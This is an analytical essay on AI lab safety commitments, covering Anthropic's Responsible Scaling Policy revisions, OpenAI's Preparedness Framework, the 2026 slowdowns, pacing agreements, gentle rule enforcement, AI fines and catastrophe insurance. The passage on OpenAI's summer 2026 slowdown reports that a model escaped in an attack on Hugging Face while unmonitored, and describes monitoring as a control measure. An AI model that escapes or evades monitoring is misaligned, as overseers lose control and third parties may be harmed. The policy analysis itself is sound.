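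Yet Anthropic also narrowed a requirement in the same month that it began to apply. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025 and removed the duty to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing a model. That may be correct, but an outside enforcer would have had to agree to the change.

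### Why version 3.0 dropped it

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic gives three main reasons.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

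Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. It had expected that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could provide alone. According to a RAND report, the strictest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will take help from national security agencies to reach. A company that promised to pause until it met such a standard might have to pause indefinitely.

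The last reason was competition. Anthropic has argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, partly because the company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Ambiguity alone seems a weak reason to drop the rule. When Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had crossed the weapons threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and since 2024 its policy had required evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold. It could afford those safeguards. A pause of unknown length would cost far more, especially if rivals kept going, so most of the case for the change rests on competition. As with the flood premiums, the commitment lasted while it was cheap. But Anthropic changed the rule before it faced an expensive pause, and it explained why publicly.

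GovAI also reports a better argument, which concerns ambiguity. If crossing a threshold triggers a costly pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic's admittedly subjective judgement about Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, came two weeks before version 3.0. Under the rule then in force, the people interpreting an unclear test result would also bear the cost of a pause if they decided the model had crossed the threshold.

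### What replaced it

Anthropic's current published policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. The table compares it with the versions before February 2026.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | Pause training and release | Explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks, and delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
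| Existing safeguards against known weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for later safeguards | Fixed tiers, largely undefined at the top | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

Anthropic must delay if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, but Anthropic can't yet do the same.

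These promises don't cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. They may also not apply when everyone is careful. Suppose all four competitors are safe, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it has strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. In other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and an April 2026 revision made clear that it remains free to do so. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's discretion, which a precommitment is supposed to remove.

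The research threshold has also changed. In April, Anthropic clarified what counts as a doubling of AI progress. In July, it added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The reasoning is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. But if research became harder for humans at the same rate as AI sped it up, AI could do most of the research without crossing the threshold.

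Repeal also doesn't take long. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect.

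### GovAI's verdict

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to view it favorably on balance. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have been credible evidence that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk but justifies a release won't have the same effect. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

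They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

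Their argument depends on how likely the company was to keep its promise. A promise that is certain to be broken is worse than none, because other people rely on it, but one with even a 1 in 5 chance of being kept might be worth retaining if a pause would prevent a great deal of harm. Nobody can now find out what Anthropic would have done. GovAI also thought the company could have bound itself more in ways that required little sacrifice, such as promising a minimum number of safety staff or requiring the board to approve the most capable models.

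The roadmap is the nearest thing to a replacement that outsiders can check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had promised an automated method for finding gaps in its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them. This is a good sign, but the goal required research effort and didn't require the company to give up a release, and Anthropic itself judged that it had succeeded.

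### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

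As written, this is closer to a pause rule than Anthropic's current policy, but it too has an escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

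Those conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which applied as soon as a rival was on track to reach a threshold. But one careless lab could still loosen the rules at others. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its filters fall to 60% and remain more protective than the rival, although 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. OpenAI would also have to argue that this added little risk, which would be easy if attackers could already use the rival's model.

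### Whether written rules caused the slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is the best test so far. OpenAI linked it to the attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of its Astra model, and the timing described earlier suggests the attack prompted the slowdown.

The written threshold seems to have mattered next. On August 7, OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). From the same day, it monitored Astra whenever the model used tools (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company acted without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold, which is how a trigger should work when tests are unclear.

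But the framework had not prevented the July attack. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then commitment works only if someone notices that its condition has been met, so a lab that underestimates its models can keep its commitment and still leave a dangerous model unmonitored.

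Eleven days after the August 7 announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. This resembles the flood premiums, since the rule was rewritten almost as soon as it became burdensome. But OpenAI also added a demanding requirement, monitoring all reinforcement learning on its more capable models, so the early signs pointed to a stricter rule. The threshold still did not keep Astra off the market. Fried (2026) reported on September 1, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that a broad release was coming soon and that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking tools.

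OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That was precommitment only if the company had written the bar down before it tested the model.

Anthropic's delay in November fits neither explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision. No written threshold required it either, since Anthropic had decided that same month that its newest model was still below the research threshold. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that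 the company had also paused the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved.

So Anthropic paused even after withdrawing its promise to do so, which is some evidence against the view that only a binding rule can make a lab stop. It also suggests that stopping may cost less than labs fear, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. But a six-week delay is a mild test, and Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. It had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began.

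A company can also easily end a delay that it chose freely. Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, but the reports include no measure of satisfactory progress. Another of the November measures looks more like Spain's formula. Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait is short, and Anthropic will have to decide what "significantly more powerful" means, but the wait applies without anyone having to feel worried or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

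### Agreeing to slow down together

If labs abandon pause rules mainly because of competition, the obvious remedy is a rule that covers every lab. In the race model described earlier, a shared rule cut the chance of catastrophe far more than one lab's restraint did. A lab that would refuse to bind itself alone could sensibly sign an agreement that also bound its rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead wants laws that slow development. Johnson describes two ways to do this. Governments could limit the computing power that labs spend on AI research, or they could block labs from training or releasing more capable models until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards labs for making their models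 safer, and suggests that Congress let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, which would provide the outside enforcement that company policies lack.

OpenAI also supports some kind of joint pacing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for labs to act collectively, combined with government measures that change the labs' incentives. It then proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said exactly where the limit would be or what a lab would have to do to pass.

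Amodei believes that a leading company can raise standards elsewhere by setting an example. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's lead also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence and that its standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Mowshowitz is right, an agreement to match the most careful lab would still leave everyone with too little protection.

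Finding a trigger may be the hardest part. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Computing power is also fairly easy to count. But neither measures danger directly, and their relationship to danger can change. In an example from Anthropic's policy, better methods make AI training three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, labs under a fixed limit on computing power could train with nine times the effective computing power after two years. Tests for dangerous abilities are more relevant, but Anthropic found them too ambiguous to settle whether its own models had crossed a line, and rival companies would have even more reason to dispute the results.

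Spain's regulators faced a similar choice and based bank buffers on loan growth, which every bank could calculate but was only loosely related to the losses that followed. The buffers were too small, but they existed when the crisis came. A crude limit on AI development could be useful in the same way if labs kept to it. A regulator could tighten the limit as better tests appeared, but could also loosen it, and labs that had spent heavily on computers they weren't allowed to use would lobby for that, as homeowners did over flood premiums in 2013.

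## Insurance, mandates and frequent small penalties

Even if every AI lab agreed to a limit, the people working under it could gradually stop following it in their daily work. In an experiment reported in *The value of ‘gentle reminder’ on safe medical behaviour* (Erev, Rodensky and colleagues, 2010), people chose 100 times between a safe action and a risky one that nearly always saved them a tiny amount but occasionally lost them 200 times as much. Everyone had read the odds. People who planned their choices in advance typically preferred the safe action, while those who chose round by round and saw each result took the risk 69% of the time in the second half. *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* (Schurr, Rodensky and Erev, 2014) similarly reports that people underweighted rare events in ongoing decisions but not when planning.

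Warnings and simulations are meant to make people feel the danger when they choose. Small penalties, legal mandates and insurance either give people a frequent reason to be careful or take the choice away from them, so they don't depend on people feeling the danger.

### Why heavy fines lose their force

A regulator could fine every violation $1,000 or fine one in every 20 violations $20,000, and the average fine per violation would be the same. Erev reports a study with the same odds, in which people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for sure and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They took the gamble about half the time before they saw any results, and 65% of the time after a few rounds of feedback. A rare fine may therefore deter people less once they have broken the rule a few times without being fined.

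Erev (2018), in *מערכות טכנולוגיות, הסתברות לחרטה ואכיפה ידידותית*, explains this by how often people regret a choice. If a gamble gains 1 shekel 90% of the time and loses 10 otherwise, someone who takes it regrets it one time in ten, while someone who refuses it regrets refusing nine times in ten. A penalty works on people who choose this way only if they regret breaking the rule most times they break it.

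*Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) reports a simulation of people who learn this way. The simulation kept the average fine per violation at 3 points and varied the chance of getting caught. When the enforcer caught 10% of violations and fined each 30 points, the simulated people broke the rule 54% of the time. When it caught 90% and fined each about 3.3 points, they broke it 11% of the time.

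The same paper reports an experiment with 80 students in groups of four. In each of 200 rounds, students chose between two buttons. One stood for obeying a rule and always gave 1 point. The other stood for breaking it and gave 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. In some groups the computer punished one violator per round. In the others it punished every violation until it had used up 200 punishments. Students broke the rule 67% of the time under the first policy and 8% under the second, which used only 56 punishments on average because violations nearly stopped.

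The students who kept breaking the rule may have been choosing sensibly. If two of them broke it in the same round, each had an even chance of keeping 3 points, an average of 1.5, so breaking the rule was the better choice as long as somebody else did it too. A regulator with few inspectors would have the same problem if all the labs cut corners at once.

In four other studies with 816 people, frequent inspections with low fines worked better than rare inspections with high fines, even though the average fine was equal. Similarly, real drivers speed about a third less often after they receive a speeding ticket, while more than doubling the fine adds little. Frequent small rewards may also work better than rare large ones. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* notes that lotteries failed to get more people vaccinated against Covid-19, while making unvaccinated people take time-consuming tests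 before entering public places seems to have worked better.

### Reminders in hospitals and factories

Erev calls the practical version gentle enforcement, which means mild penalties for nearly every violation. The hospital study tested it in five wards of the Rambam Medical Center in Haifa, where doctors and nurses often skipped gloves when drawing blood or inserting a drip. The staff agreed that they sometimes forgot, and promised to remind each other. Observers who looked like ordinary visitors recorded what happened over two years.

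In one ward, staff followed the glove rules 55% of the time before the agreement, more than 80% two months later and about 90% eventually. The other wards improved by similar amounts. Staff gave only about five reminders a day per ward in the first month, and fewer later. Half came from nurses correcting doctors. Erev and colleagues think people mostly put on gloves to avoid being reminded.

The study had no comparison wards without reminders, and department heads received the observers' results every month, which might have improved behaviour by itself. But one ward improved slowly even though it was observed too. Its head nurse thought gloves were more trouble than they were worth and accepted the new rule only after six months. This suggests that the agreement mattered and that gentle enforcement depends on people who already accept the rule.

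The largest field test took place in 11 Israeli factories. Managers there were supposed to fine workers 700 shekels for breaking safety rules but hardly ever did, according to a *Haaretz* article that Grunberg quotes in *Overreaction*. Under the new system, supervisors wrote down the violation and made a friendly remark, for example that a worker without ear protection wouldn't be able to hear their grandchildren. They imposed a fine only if the worker repeated the violation. Violations fell from 50% to 10%.

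Erev's 2018 article describes the typical penalty differently. Each worker received 100 tickets for a lottery with a very small chance of a prize, and lost one ticket per violation. Either way the penalty was tiny, so the near certainty of being noticed probably explains most of the effect. Luria, Zohar and Erev (2008), in *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs*, found that workers' visibility to their supervisors affects how well such programmes work.

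Reminders without a penalty may achieve little. *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* reports a laboratory game, designed with pandemics in mind, in which people made the responsible choice 9% of the time with no intervention. The rate stayed at 9% with an app that only alerted them and rose to 85% with one that always enforced the rule.

A small penalty can't make up for rare enforcement, because an employer who doesn't expect an inspection has little reason to worry about a small fine. California has required employers since 1991 to look for workplace hazards, fix them and train their staff. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that employers had broken this rule more often than any other state safety standard in every year since then, and that the average penalty was $150. Inspectors cited employers for breaking it in about a quarter of their visits.

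Inspections needn't be constant to help. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared more than 400 California firms that the state inspected at random with similar firms it did not inspect. According to a summary from Harvard, injuries fell at the inspected firms, and each inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. In Bangladesh, where the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed 1,134 people in 2013, Laura Boudreau tested closer supervision at 84 clothing factories. Columbia Business School reports that foreign buyers spent six months monitoring whether the factories' safety committees followed the law, and safety improved.

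### Routine checks at AI labs

No one has tried gentle enforcement on an AI lab's safety procedures, but it might suit failures like the long-running gap in Anthropic's weapons filters. An automated test that sent a forbidden request through every type of account each night would probably have found the gap within a day. A similar test could check whether a training run can reach the internet. If a test failed, the affected work could stop for a short, fixed time, regardless of how dangerous the failure seemed.

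Suppose skipping a weekly filter test saves a team $100,000 in delays. An inspector could fine the team $20 million with a 1% chance of catching each skipped test, or $200,000 with near certainty. The average fine per skipped test is about $200,000 under both policies, so skipping loses money on average. But with the larger, rarer fine, a team that skipped the test every week for a year would have a 59% chance of never being fined, and its members would then have seen only violations that went unpunished.

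Frequent small penalties suit precautions that staff accept but neglect. They won't stop a lab that expects $2 billion from a release, because the lab would pay the $200,000 penalty and go ahead. A regulator can also check only what it can observe. It can test whether a filter is on, but it can't confirm that a model has no hidden abilities. If checks reward paperwork, labs may improve their paperwork instead of their precautions.

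Today's AI laws include penalties for breaking procedural rules. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't publish the required documents, report a serious incident or follow its own safety framework. This gives some legal force to the written commitments described earlier, although a company may still rewrite its framework. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties start in January 2027.

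The EU's maximum is far higher. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

Going by the experiments, the size of these fines matters less than how often developers expect to be fined. As people gain experience, they discount rare penalties, such as a €600 million fine that the Commission might impose once in a decade. California's smaller penalty could work better if officials checked every month whether each lab had followed its own framework. If they mostly wait for labs to report incidents, the law could end up like the state's workplace rule, which employers broke for decades.

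### Making people buy flood insurance

A mandate removes the decision, so it doesn't have to change anyone's view of the risk. Few Americans bought flood insurance in the national programme's early years, according to RAND's *Evaluating National Flood Insurance*. Congress therefore passed laws in 1973 and 1994 requiring owners of buildings in official flood zones to have it if they have a loan from a federally regulated or insured lender. RAND credits the requirement with part of the programme's growth to more than 4.5 million policies.

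Compliance has varied widely. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at the victims of one flood in Maine and another in Texas. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (1990) reports that about 22% of the properties required to have insurance in Maine didn't have it, compared with 79% in Texas. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (1992) calls this a limited review, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole country.

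The comparison with voluntary insurance is also rough. Before Hurricane Sandy, New York's flood zone had about three times as many policies per house as the area just outside it, where insurance was voluntary, but houses in the zone were also more likely to flood. Only about 20% of the New York City households that Sandy flooded had flood insurance (Bradt, Kousky and Wing, 2021), and the share was similar when Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston. The mandate doesn't cover people who own their homes outright or live outside the mapped zone.

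Some homeowners who must have flood insurance let it lapse. *Flood Insurance Coverage of Federal Housing Administration Single-Family Homes* matched government-backed mortgages in North Carolina and Florida with insurance records and found that a substantial share of the homes in high-risk zones were uninsured or not continuously insured. Some of these homes may have been exempt because their owners had raised them above flood level. Lenders have to verify the insurance, and at least ten federal bodies oversee the lenders. Even so, GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021) reports that missing or insufficient insurance was the most common violation regulators found.

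The mandate has also caused harms that Congress presumably didn't intend. Blickle and Santos (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of "Mandatory" Flood Insurance*, studied updates to the flood maps, which can change who must buy insurance without changing how likely a house is to flood. Where the requirement applied, banks made fewer and smaller mortgage loans, and the drop was largest for people with low incomes or poor credit scores. Many households settled just outside the areas where insurance was required, where they could still get a loan but also be flooded. After disasters, debts and missed payments rose sharply in those areas.

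AI laws draw similar lines, usually covering only developers above a certain size or models above a certain amount of computing power. Some risky work could move to companies just below the line. A charge that rose gradually with the danger would avoid this, and insurance premiums are supposed to work roughly that way.

### What a premium can and cannot do

A house with a 1% chance each year of $200,000 in flood damage has an expected loss of $2,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $2,700 to cover its own costs as well. The owner may never experience a flood but gets the bill every year. If raising the house halves the risk and the insurer takes $1,000 off the premium, the owner pays less even in years without a flood. The premium works like a frequent small penalty for taking the risk, and wanting a lower bill is enough reason to reduce it.

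An AI lab could face the same incentive, but three conditions that make house insurance work are missing or weak.

- Losses should be mostly independent. If 1,000 houses each have a 1% chance of burning down and are far apart, the insurer can expect around ten claims a year and almost never more than 20. If one event could destroy them all, it has a 1% chance of 1,000 claims. A flaw in a widely used AI model could harm all its users at once.
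- The insurer needs a loss history. Without one, it might put the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which implies an expected loss of $100 million or $1 million.
- The insurer must be able to pay. If it covers only the first $20 billion of the catastrophe in the earlier example, a safeguard that halved the 1 in 1,000 chance would cut the premium by about $10 million, a tiny fraction of what it would save society.

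Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, make it pay part of each loss, refuse to cover it without certain safeguards, fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But some insurers have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information that might help someone sue them.

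Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers can punish a company for an ordinary faulty product by buying elsewhere, an option bystanders don't have. An insurer with money at stake might also correct the overconfidence that Trout suspects among AI developers. But insurers have biases too, and a long period without a catastrophe could lead them to lower premiums, much as banks became less cautious before 2008.

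Trout doesn't expect a good insurance market to appear by itself, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Insurers have also begun to limit cover for more routine AI harms. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harms from generative AI. A company whose policy has such a clause would need separate cover or have to bear the loss itself.

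Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would make the main AI developers insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that they own together. They could not use an insurer that is owned by one developer and covers only that developer, since this would just move money between the developer's own accounts. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so would have a reason to care about their safeguards. A single insurer would also have no rivals to undercut. Trout has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but the mandate would exclude most ordinary cover.

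Gabriel Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers create a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors, whereas an insurer that judges a lab too leniently may lose its own money.

### Putting a price on disasters that haven't happened

Insurers would still need a way to price catastrophes with no record of past losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which one team writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Underwriters, who price risks for insurance companies, then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, and decision makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process as they think of new dangers.

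The method sorts catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round is meant to move some from the last group into the second. In the simplest version of the underlying model, the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average yearly loss is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by their average size. An analyst who uses only past AI catastrophes gets zero. Suppose underwriters instead consider three scenarios, with yearly chances of 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 and losses of $20 billion, $100 billion and $500 billion. The expected losses are $100 million, $200 million and $500 million, or $800 million a year in total. That still leaves out whatever the writers failed to imagine.

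Carpenter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method gives better estimates than relying on history alone. They haven't shown that real underwriters would meet those assumptions, or that anyone would decide differently after seeing the results. They want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, so that nobody prices their own story. This should help, but the underwriters would still read the stories, and detailed stories can inflate estimates.

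Part of the idea comes from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government shares their largest losses. The Treasury collects data from insurers in the programme, and its 2024 request required them to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers after an imaginary attack. In this scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind.

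Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would be cheap compared with most of the proposals above, and could reveal that dozens of insurers had promised to pay for the same event. But insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate only how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that is, and a lab can't decide whether to release a model from a loss estimate alone.

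An AI lab can do much more to reduce the chance that its model causes a disaster than the owner of an office tower can do to reduce the chance of a terrorist attack. Insurance premiums could therefore change a lab's behaviour more than a building owner's. If the government promised to share insurers' losses, as it does for terrorism, cover would be easier to sell, but premiums would have less effect on how labs behave.

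All these methods could also produce estimates that are too high and keep useful technology off the market. Suppose writers produce 100 scenarios, each with a loss of $100 billion, and cautious underwriters never put the yearly chance of any of them below 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would be at least $10 billion a year, even if every scenario were nearly impossible, and each scenario the writers added would raise it further. A lab that had to pay a premium based on that estimate might abandon a model that would have helped millions of people.

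Carpenter and colleagues think their method would restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because an underwriter has to give each frightening story a specific and often small probability. In a real market, an insurer that overestimated the risk would lose customers to one that didn't. That competitive pressure disappears if underwriters only fill in a form, and it would be weak under Trout's single mutual, where labs would have to trust the insurer's figures or challenge them directly.

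One partial safeguard against exaggerated risk estimates is to have underwriters price smaller accidents too. If they predicted five AI accidents a year costing over $100 million each, and only two happened in three years, they would have good reason to lower those estimates. They would have less reason to lower their estimate for a catastrophe, which may have different causes, but a lab could at least see whether its underwriters tended to exaggerate.
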